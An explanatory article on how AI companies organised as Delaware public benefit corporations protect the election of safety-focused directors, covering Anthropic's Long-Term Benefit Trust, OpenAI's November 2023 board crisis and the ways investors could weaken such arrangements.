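# Protecting the election of safety-focused directors at public-benefit AI companies

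## How directors are elected, and how a right to elect them can be lost

A company's board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and must approve the largest decisions. Stockholders normally elect the board, with votes in proportion to their shares. Some AI companies instead let a "mission elector", a separate body set up to serve the company's mission, choose some or all of the directors. These companies are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the mission elector is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and it elects a majority of the board. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints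 the whole board of the operating company. Both arrangements are meant to make the board answer to a public mission as well as to investors.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, so the strength of a mission elector's right depends on Delaware's General Corporation Law and on each company's charter, the public founding document that is filed with the state and overrides the company's bylaws. Delaware's default rules protect a right to elect directors rather well against direct attacks but poorly against indirect ones. Most of the drafting effort goes into adding protection against indirect attacks.

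### Electing, removing and replacing a board

Section 211, in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, requires a yearly stockholders' meeting to elect directors. Each share carries one vote unless the charter sets another number, and under the default rule in section 216 the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. An alliance with 50.1% of the vote can therefore fill every seat open to that vote. A charter can limit this power by allowing cumulative voting, which lets a minority give all its votes to one candidate. A board that expects to lose an election can't delay it for long, because any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for company disputes, to order the meeting. They must wait until 30 days after the appointed date or, if the company set no date, 13 months after the last meeting.

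Under section 141, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the bylaws set the number of board seats unless the charter does. Which document sets the number matters because stockholders can amend the bylaws on their own, under section 109, whereas a charter amendment has to start with the board. Board meetings need a quorum, which by default is a majority of all seats, filled or empty, and decisions then take a majority of the directors present. The bylaws can lower the quorum to as little as a third of the seats unless the charter prevents it.

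Only stockholders, not fellow directors, can remove a director. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* illustrates the rule with *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk a board. Stockholders need not give a reason, with two exceptions. On a staggered board, where only some of the directors come up for election each year, they need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Where a charter allows cumulative voting, a large enough minority can block the removal of a director without cause. Companies cannot add other exceptions. Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates for Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016) recounts a 2015 case in which the board of VAALCO, an oil company, tried to rely on charter and bylaw clauses that allowed removal only for cause, but the judge struck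 them down. So a company with an ordinary, unstaggered board cannot make its safety-minded directors secure just by requiring cause for removal.

When a seat becomes vacant between elections, or the company creates a new one, section 223 lets the remaining directors fill it, even if there are too few of them for a quorum. This is also a default that the charter or bylaws can change.

### A class of stock with its own directors

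A body without shares has no vote under any of these rules, so a company that wants a mission elector has to issue it some. Section 151, in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*, allows classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, and section 141(d) allows the charter to give any class the right to elect one or more directors. Section 102 requires the charter to set out the powers of each class that it fixes. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a familiar commercial arrangement in which venture capital firms that back a start-up usually take preferred stock and seats on the board. A mission elector's special share also carries votes for directors, but it gives no claim on profits.

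A reserved seat is a board seat that only one class of stock can fill. Only that class can remove its director without cause. Section 141 limits this protection to removal without cause, so the voting stockholders as a whole can apparently still remove a reserved director for serious misconduct. If a reserved seat falls vacant between elections, then of the remaining directors, only those elected by the same class can fill it, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. A charter can also give some directors more than one vote each, so that two directors with three votes each would outvote five directors with one vote each.

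The main protection is the class vote, a separate vote in which one class of stock must approve a change whatever the other stockholders decide. Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, sets out how a company amends its charter. The board first adopts a resolution proposing the amendment and declaring it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. If the amendment would change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of a class in a way that adversely affects that class, a majority of the class must also approve, even if the charter gives it no vote on amendments. Drafters can also require a supermajority, such as 75% or 85%, and section 242(b)(4) then requires at least the same vote to repeal that requirement.

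Courts have read the trigger for the default class vote narrowly. In 2024, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled on charter amendments at Fox and Snap that shielded officers from some lawsuits, according to the opinion published by the Delaware Courts. Holders of non-voting stock argued that the amendments took away a power of their class. They lost because the right to sue belongs to stockholders in general and isn't specific to their class. The same court held in 1942 that a company could enlarge a superior class of stock without a separate vote of the class below it, even though this put more stock ahead of the lower class, according to LexPlug's *Hartford Accident & Indemnity Co. v. W. S. Dickey Clay Manufacturing Co*. A right to elect four directors surely counts as a special right, but the weight of those four depends on how many other directors are on the board. Under the 1942 reasoning,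 a loss of weight alone may not trigger a class vote.

Section 151 also allows a company to issue shares that it may buy back, or that convert into another class when a specified event occurs, and that event can be someone's decision. If a charter includes such a term, the special share can lose its votes under its own terms, without a charter amendment that would require a class vote.

### What benefit status adds and what it leaves out

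Any Delaware corporation can create reserved seats, whether or not it is a PBC, and a PBC need not have any. PBC status adds a duty under section 365, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. The board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is, in short, to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The duty gives directors legal room to hold back a profitable product because it looks dangerous.

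The law holds directors to this duty only loosely. They satisfy it by making an informed, disinterested decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors owe no duty to the public beneficiaries as such, so those beneficiaries cannot sue. Stockholders can sue under Section 367 if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. Delaware sets no minimum holding for comparable suits at ordinary corporations, according to a commentary on Open Casebook, a library of legal teaching texts.

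In a private company worth $100 billion, with one class of shares, plaintiffs would need about $2 billion of stock to sue. After a listing, they would need only $2 million. A mission elector that owns only special shares might not qualify in either case, because such shares are typically few and have no market price. Enforcement therefore rests mainly with investors, whose financial interest the balance is partly meant to restrain.

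The PBC subchapter also does not reserve any board seats. A "benefit director", whom a company might appoint to look after its public purpose, is optional in Delaware, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020). A PBC that adds no provisions of its own elects its board as any other company does. Anthropic gave this as its reason for creating the trust when it described the structure publicly in 2023. Benefit status permits directors to weigh the public interest, the company argued, but only stockholders can elect, remove and sue them, and those rights shape directors' incentives. The argument is a sound reading of the statute, and it implies that a trust must keep its stockholder rights to be of any use.

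A company can give up benefit status fairly easily. Until 2020, Delaware required holders of two-thirds of the outstanding shares to approve a company's move into or out of the PBC form. Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) reports that a majority is now enough. The threshold for entering the form had already been lowered to two-thirds, a change the law firm WSGR dates to 2015. The legislature wanted to make the form attractive, and investors are more willing to accept a form they can leave. But this means a mission elector cannot assume that the company will remain a PBC.

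xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dropped its status with almost nobody noticing. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form, with the stated aim of a material positive impact on society and the environment. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* noted at the time that Nevada law would require a yearly public report measured against an outside standard. By 9 May 2024 the company had ended its benefit status. It made no announcement, and the change became widely known only in August 2025, when the broadcaster CNBC reported it from Nevada state records.

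The episode is more significant because Nevada's voting rule is stricter than Delaware's. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*, ending benefit status takes two-thirds of the votes of every class and series of stock, including classes that otherwise have no vote. The same threshold applies if the company ends its status through a merger. Even a threshold this high does little to prevent the change when the stockholders agree. If an independent body had held even a small class of xAI's stock, the Nevada rule would have given it a veto. Delaware's majority rule would not have done so unless the charter added a veto.

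Directors chosen by a mission elector owe the same legal duties as their colleagues, to the corporation and all its stockholders, and in a PBC they share the same duty to balance, unless the charter provides otherwise. A mission director who neglects safety breaches no special obligation, and one who ignores the stockholders' interests altogether is as exposed to a lawsuit as any other director. "Safety-focused" therefore describes who chose a director and why, and seldom refers to a legal office. The elector's influence comes from choosing people whose judgment it trusts and being able to replace them.

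### A seven-seat board under attack

This example uses an invented Delaware PBC with seven directors. A trust holds a single special share, which elects four of them and carries no other voting rights and no economic rights. The ordinary stockholders elect the other three. The bylaws set the number of seats, and the charter doesn't address anything else that matters here. An alliance of investors holds 50.1% of the ordinary vote, has filled all three ordinary seats with its own people, and wants control of the board.

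Suppose the alliance tries to amend the charter to delete the special share's right. The board must propose any amendment, and the four mission directors would outvote the other three. If the board did propose it, the trust would vote as a class and refuse. Holding 99% of the ordinary vote would not help the alliance at either step.

So the alliance leaves the charter alone and instead votes through a bylaw that adds two ordinary seats to the board, raising it from seven to nine. Stockholders can do this without the board, and 50.1% of the vote is enough. Since nobody has amended the charter, section 242 gives the trust no class vote, and the trust still elects four directors, as the charter provides. But by default the sitting board, which the mission directors still control, may fill newly created ordinary seats. A careful alliance would therefore add a sentence to the bylaw leaving the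 new seats to a stockholder vote. It would then win both, and the trust's directors would be outnumbered five to four.

A court might be persuaded to intervene, but the trust would be asking a judge to add a promise that the charter's drafters left out. The drafters could easily have protected the trust's majority. If they had fixed the board at seven in the charter, the alliance could not have enlarged it without an amendment proposed by a board it did not control. They could also have let the trust elect "a majority of the directors" instead of four, so that the trust gained seats as the board grew, or given the mission directors extra votes under section 141(d).

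With five directors to four, the alliance can use a merger to eliminate the reserved seats. It forms a shell, an empty company whose charter has no reserved seats, and merges the business into it. Section 251, in the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, requires approval by each company's board and then by a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote. It contains no class-vote requirement like the one in section 242. The merger agreement can convert the special share into a small sum of cash or cancel it. Alternatively, the alliance could keep the original company by merging the shell into it and using the merger agreement to rewrite the original company's entire charter.

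The order of events matters because the mission directors would have voted down the merger if the alliance had proposed it while they still held the board four to three. Their majority was the trust's only defence against a merger, since the special share had no vote on one. Delaware courts have tended to hold drafters to their exact words on this point. A mission elector with only a minority of the seats cannot block a merger through the board.

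The alliance may also get what it wants by waiting. If mission directors on the original seven-seat board resign and the trust is slow to replace them, one empty reserved seat is enough to end the trust's majority. The board is then split three to three, so the mission directors can block a proposal but cannot pass one. With two seats empty, they lose three to two. A director whose term has run out stays in office until a successor arrives, so the danger comes from resignations, deaths and seats that the trust never filled.

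When all four reserved seats are empty, the ordinary directors cannot fill them by default, and only the trust can vote for their replacements. The three ordinary directors also fall short of the quorum of four, so the board cannot hold a valid meeting until the quorum is changed. But the alliance can lower the quorum by bylaw to three, which is above the statutory minimum of one third. Its three directors can then meet by themselves and approve a merger agreement, and the alliance can complete the merger with 50.1% of the ordinary vote. The trust formally keeps its right to elect directors until the merger cancels its share.

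Disagreement among trustees can leave board seats vacant, just as neglect can. Section 217 of the Delaware Code partly addresses this for trustees who hold stock together. Unless the trust document provides otherwise, a majority of those voting binds the rest, and if the vote is evenly split, any trustee can ask the court to appoint another person to break the tie. However, the court has to be asked, and no trustee has a reason to ask if all of them are content to wait.

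### The routes by which an elector loses the right

The invented alliance used only some of the available means. A mission elector can lose its power over the board in any of these ways:

- Amendment of the charter, where the elector consents or the charter's own terms allow others to act without it.
- Merger or relocation. A company can also convert into a corporation of another state, with a new charter and different default rules, and the elector needs a veto over that as much as over a merger.
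- Dilution of seats, when the board grows and the reserved seats do not. A related danger is a charter that authorises more special shares than the elector holds, because the board can issue the remainder to somebody else.
- Transfer or conversion of the special share. Stock is transferable unless something restricts it, and a share that converts on a stated event can lose its votes overnight.
- Capture of the elector. The share stays where it is, while the people who vote it come to depend on the company, its founders or its investors, or owe their own appointment to them.
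- Non-use, when the elector leaves seats empty or reappoints whomever management suggests.
- Outside pressure from employees, investors or business partners, who can force directors out of seats that nobody had the legal power to take from them. Fan and Nguyen recount how this happened at OpenAI in November 2023.

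## OpenAI in November 2023: a board with full legal power that was replaced in days

In November 2023, only OpenAI's directors could vote on who sat on its board, not its investors, employees or business partners. Four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday, yet three of them had agreed to give up their seats by the following Tuesday night.

### A board that elected itself

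In November 2023, the top entity in OpenAI's structure was OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit with no stockholders. OpenAI adopted its present structure, in which a foundation appoints the board of a PBC, later. The nonprofit's 2016 bylaws, which appear in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator, made all directors "members" of the nonprofit while they served. Only members could elect directors, remove them with or without cause, set the number of seats or amend the bylaws, so the board was its own mission elector.

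A majority of the members could act by signing a document, without holding a meeting or notifying the rest. To act as a board, the directors needed either a meeting with at least 48 hours' notice or every director's signature. Together these rules let four directors out of six act without warning. As members, they could remove the other two from the board by signing a document, and as the only directors left, they could then unanimously dismiss the chief executive. What the four directors did in November fits this route, although the members had probably amended the bylaws by 2023, since the original text allowed at most seven directors and OpenAI (2019) listed eight when it announced its for-profit arm.

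The nonprofit controlled the business through a company it owned, which ran both the for-profit partnership and the subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49%. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns. OpenAI also capped those returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

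Three outside directors left OpenAI's board between January and July 2023, according to a *Wired* article that AIPressRoom reposted, and their seats were still empty late in the year. That left three executives (chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened because the three seats stayed empty.

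### The five days

On 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) draws these details from the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman and others of betraying the nonprofit mission.

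The directors announced the decision on Friday 17 November. They wrote in a statement published by OpenAI (2023) that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. They gave no examples. They also took Brockman off the board but asked him to stay as president, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had known nothing in advance (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

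By Saturday, under pressure from investors and staff, the directors were discussing Altman's return. They were also discussing a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the merger, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The idea was consistent with OpenAI's public statement in 2019 that it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing.

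On Sunday the negotiations over Altman's return broke down. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a "configuration" for the board, and that he and Nadella, neither of whom had a vote on the matter, had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work. The directors publicly stood by their decision and replaced Murati, who was working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Shear soon threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

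On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research lab. OpenAI's staff then sent the directors a letter threatening to follow them. Fortune (2023) reported early on that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed, and its reporter understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter. By the end of the day 747 of 770 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed. The signatories called for the resignation of every director, the appointment of two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and the return of Altman and Brockman. They also wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, according to the passage reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless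 the board leaves*.

Many of the signatories also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging a sale of existing shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put it in doubt. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the letter might have meant more if its signatories had not stood to gain financially. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that she signed because she expected the staff to end up otherwise at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

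Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Brockman came back as president. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft later gained a non-voting observer on the board.

### What the directors could do and what they could sustain

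On Monday night the directors still had all their legal powers. Three of the four remaining members opposed Altman's return, and under the 2016 rules those three could have removed Sutskever, filled the empty seats with anyone they liked and ignored the letter. Nobody had amended the bylaws to weaken the board, no court had ruled against it, and no stockholder could call a meeting to replace its members. Taylor and Summers could join only if the existing members elected them.

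The directors won concessions when they negotiated their departure. The staff had asked for every director to leave, but D'Angelo stayed. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at first, and of the two people the staff had suggested as directors, only Taylor got a seat.

The directors could not keep the company running without its staff. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would betray the mission. Toner replied to the effect that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who recalled the exchange in his deposition, thought that could be true in extreme circumstances but not in these. Toner's answer was defensible as a statement about the directors' duties, since a charity for the safe development of AI need not preserve a particular business. But closing OpenAI would probably have moved its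 researchers to Microsoft, beyond the nonprofit's control. Sutskever told the jury in 2026 that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because it promised work with the same colleagues to employees who might otherwise have hesitated to resign. Microsoft was also better able than most partners to withstand a collapse. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would still have had a position in the technology. The venture investors were more exposed because they had no vote and their holdings might become worthless, but an expert quoted by Fortune (2023) pointed out that they still had influence because they supplied the capital.

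Resigning also made it harder for the directors to object later. Aprill and colleagues note that Delaware lets only a charity's members sue on its behalf. Under OpenAI's bylaws, a director who left the board immediately stopped being a member. After that, enforcing the mission was mainly up to the state attorneys general.

### Weak rights or a badly handled decision?

Taylor and Summers formed a committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The firm found that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust between them and him had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found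 that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman rejoined the board after the investigation.

The former directors' accounts partly support this. Toner wrote in November 2023 that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow its work. At the 2026 trial, she described a pattern of deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of board processes. Murati, who had no part in the vote, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. But trust and safety are harder to separate than WilmerHale's finding suggests. Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned OpenAI's safety processes, and directors can't check whether the company is safe if they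 can't rely on what its chief executive tells them.

Many critics think the directors lost because they handled the decision badly. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) called the reasons for the clash "speculative and vague" two months later. Nadella told the jury that the episode looked like "amateur city" and that the directors never gave clear answers. Sutskever's insider testimony supports the criticism. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, and most of its screenshots came from Murati. He sent it only to them because he feared Altman would otherwise make the discussions disappear. He didn't check its second-hand claims with the people it named and knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

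Murati's role is the best evidence for this view. She had supplied much of the case against Altman, but according to Toner she would not serve as interim chief executive unless the directors could "legitimize" their decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would have done that. If the directors had secured her public support before they acted, the staff might have split. Instead, employees heard one vague sentence from the board and then saw Murati, the interim chief executive, side with Altman.

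Even with better handling, the share sale and Microsoft's interest in keeping the team together would have remained. Toner and McCauley later argued in *The Economist* that self-regulation of this kind can't be enforced under "the pressure of immense profit incentives", and that governments must step in. It is impossible to tell from one episode how much of the defeat was due to money and how much to poor preparation. Either way, stronger election rights would not have protected the directors, who already had every such right a board can have.

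### "It can't happen to us"

That weekend, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. Israel told TIME in May 2024 that he had answered no. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said only that the company's checks and balances made it "much harder for something like that to happen".

Israel was right in November 2023 because Anthropic's trust did not elect its first director until May 2024. Anthropic also had more lasting differences from OpenAI. Its stockholders elect the other directors, so investors have a voice on the board and are less likely to learn of a dismissal from a press release. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive and would have to act through the directors they elect. But once those directors form a majority, they can dismiss a chief executive over the others' objections, so Israel's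 assurance does not hold for that board, though Amodei's may.

The investors were asking whether directors could suddenly remove a successful chief executive. Someone who cares about the mission would also ask whether employees and partners could force out safety-minded directors, and Israel's answer does not rule that out. Anthropic's staff can resign, as OpenAI's could, and *TIME* questioned whether Anthropic's structure would withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, which had together invested about $6 billion.

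Anthropic has one advantage that OpenAI lacked. OpenAI's directors had to agree on their successors with the people pressing them to leave. If directors elected by Anthropic's trust resigned under similar pressure, the trustees, who own no shares in the company, would choose their replacements. The pressure would then shift to the trustees, who could keep appointing safety-minded directors but could not make the staff stay.

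## Anthropic's trust from 2023 to its stock market filing

Anthropic's trustees can keep appointing safety-minded directors under pressure only if nobody can easily replace the trustees or cancel their right to appoint directors. How easily someone could do either depends mostly on Anthropic's charter and on the trust agreement, the contract that sets the trustees' powers and duties. The charter is public, but the trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, so outsiders have had to judge the trust from the charter and from what Anthropic and its lawyers chose to disclose.

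### A committee that became a trust

Anthropic first wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A investment round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime, according to Anthropic, lawyers and governance scholars looked for weaknesses in the design. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the trust that replaced the committee. Morley, a Yale law professor, and Berger and Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel. When the company closed its Series C round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which gives the trust, its only holder, the right to elect and remove some of the directors. At the same time, it reserved a board seat for the Series C and later investors.

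In an ordinary trust, the trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Its goal matches the company's, so the trustees, much like the directors, have a duty to balance competing interests rather than to pursue safety alone. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with narrow powers that keep the trust under Delaware's law and courts.

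Five voting trustees make the trust's decisions. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and serving trustees choose later ones, much as at a nonprofit hospital. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment and consider their views, but the trustees make the final choice. Terms last one year, so trustees regularly decide whether to reappoint each colleague. Investors have no vote on appointments or reappointments, which protects the trust from capture by investors. The short terms also create a risk, because a majority of trustees can drop a dissenting colleague within a year.

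The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and then three. Each increase depended on a date or on the amount of money raised. The charter set the last increase for 24 May 2027 or, if earlier, eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which Zach Stein-Perlman wrote after obtaining the charter in June 2024, reports that the trust gained the right to a second seat that July and a third that November. The fundraising condition was met first, so the trust could elect a majority two and a half years before the fixed date.

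Anthropic gave two reasons for the slow start. It wanted time to correct an experiment, and it thought a young company works best with few parties governing it, while a mature one affects more outsiders and needs more checks.

### Notice, information and enforcement

Class T stock also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain decisions. From July 2024, Anthropic had to give the trustees five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock with half or more of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he admitted that he didn't know how much such a rule would burden the company. The trustees can't veto the deal under this notice rule, but in those five days they can press the directors they elected or replace them, which works only if they have successors ready.

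A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding expense or effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. An Anthropic employee, defending the trust in an online debate, said that before a new model is released, the trustees receive reports on its dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic also consults them on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling increasingly dangerous models.

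Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to sue the trustees if they break its rules. Delaware's statute allows the trust agreement to name those people. Anthropic's agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held a sufficient percentage of the equity for a sufficient time, according to Morley and colleagues, who give neither figure.

Stein-Perlman at first thought this looked like an easy way to subvert the trust. He later reported advice, which he had not verified, that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. The advice fits the statute, but the rules trustees must follow include the duty to balance. If the trustees elected directors who shelved a lucrative model, an investor group might sue them for neglecting the company's profits. Whether it could win would depend on the wording of the trust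 agreement. Morley and colleagues do not mention an enforcer who could sue on the public's behalf if the trustees neglected safety.

### The amendment rule in the 2024 charter

Anthropic wanted a trust that investors could not easily undo "while the stakes are high", but it doubted that anyone gets such a structure right at the first attempt. The drafters therefore wrote a single set of amendment procedures for the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the company and the trust. The trustees can agree on changes with the stockholders. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, they could instead agree on changes with the directors. This second option presumably lapsed because the trustees and the directors they had chosen could otherwise have rewritten the arrangement without asking investors.

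A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe", and it protects stockholders against trustees who misuse their position. The required supermajority rises over time, on the theory that experience will accumulate and the technology will become more powerful.

The 2024 charter contained actual numbers. Until the first anniversary of the final phase-in date, which fell in November 2025, a change to the Class T terms had to pass one of two tests:

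- Group test: a majority of the voting common stock held by the founders, a majority of the Series A preferred stock, and a majority of the voting power of all other voting preferred stock.
- Overall test: at least 75% of the voting power of all stock entitled to vote generally.

From that anniversary on, the thresholds were higher:

- Group test: at least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, at least 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and at least 75% of the voting power of all other voting preferred stock.
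- Overall test: at least 85% of the voting power of all stock entitled to vote generally.

These figures excluded non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own Class T stock. In both periods, at least 75% of the board also had to agree.

This rule is a poor match for the failsafe that Anthropic had described, because stockholders could not meet the board requirement by themselves. On a board of five, 75% means four directors, so any two directors chosen by the trust could block an amendment that every stockholder wanted. AI Lab Watch noticed the mismatch and suggested that Anthropic's description might refer to the trust agreement.

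Delaware law supports that suggestion, because the class vote under section 242 would let the trustees refuse a charter amendment that deleted their rights. To let stockholders overrule the trustees, lawyers would have to give stockholders power over the trustees themselves. A trust agreement could do this by letting stockholders replace the trustees, direct their votes or end the trust.

### Who could have blocked a change

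This example uses invented numbers to show how the two tests interact. Suppose the stock that counts has 100 votes. Seven founders hold 40 in equal parts, Series A investors hold 10, later investors with voting preferred stock hold 30, and employees and others hold 20. Until November 2025, the group test required only a little over 40 votes, if they came from the right people. Afterwards it required at least 57.5. The table assumes that everyone not listed in a row votes for the change.

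| Who votes against | Votes against | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Series A investors | 10 | Passes the overall test | Passes the overall test |
| Two founders | 11.4 | Passes both tests | Passes the overall test |
| Three founders | 17.1 | Passes both tests | Fails |
| Later investors with two-thirds of their group's votes | 20 | Passes the overall test | Fails |
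| All employees and others | 20 | Passes both tests | Passes the group test |
| All seven founders | 40 | Fails | Fails |

Five founders would have had to object to stop a change under the earlier thresholds, and three are enough under the later ones. Employees cannot stop a change in either period, because the group test ignores them. A change that passes still needs 75% of the board, or four of the five directors, so the trust's directors can block it if the trust has filled at least two seats. Until May 2025 the trust's only director was Jay Kreps, who could not have blocked the vote alone, and the trust would have had to rely on its class vote under Delaware law.

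The distribution of votes is only partly known. According to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders held between 241 and 245 million Class A shares on 30 September 2026, about a seventh of the group's total. If their voting common stock was split the same way under the 2024 charter, reaching 75% of it took six founders, so any two could defeat the group test. But the charter left the definition of "Founders" to an unpublished voting agreement. The size of the other groups was also unpublished, and some shares from a single funding round carried votes while others did not. Stein-Perlman tried to reconstruct the holdings and gave up, though he ended up thinking the thresholds were reasonable. He had worried that Amazon and Google might together hold enough stock to reach a supermajority, but neither company held voting shares.

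### The charter just before the listing

Anthropic amended the charter repeatedly as it grew. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* quotes a version dated 7 May 2026, and another amendment followed in September as the company prepared to list. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the September terms. The board now had seven seats. Common stockholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Holders of voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi, and the trust could elect four. The company had merged the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one.

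loops found nothing in this charter that would let other stockholders override the trust. The Class T share could convert into ordinary common stock, but only if the trust consented and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. Stein-Perlman had come close to the same reading in 2024, when he noticed a clause that seemed to bar Anthropic from disempowering the trust for as long as the Class T stock existed. He thought that this "seems crazy" and assumed that he had misunderstood. With two readers finding the same thing in versions two years apart, and with section 242 pointing the same way, the reading is probably right. It follows that any stockholder override had to be in the trust agreement, as loops concluded. Anthropic had said in 2023 that an override existed, and the listing documents contain one for founders and employees acting together, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic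 Files Its S-1*.

The trust also appears to be a party to the voting agreement, because the charter's limits on transferring Class T stock exempt the trust's entry into that agreement. Such a contract could oblige the trust to vote for particular people, though there is no evidence that this one does.

An empty board seat was a more immediate weakness. Kreps resigned in May 2026, which loops thinks was probably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders. When the board ties, the charter gives the chief executive a second vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. If the two groups had disagreed, for example over whether to delay a model, Dario Amodei would have decided, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority.

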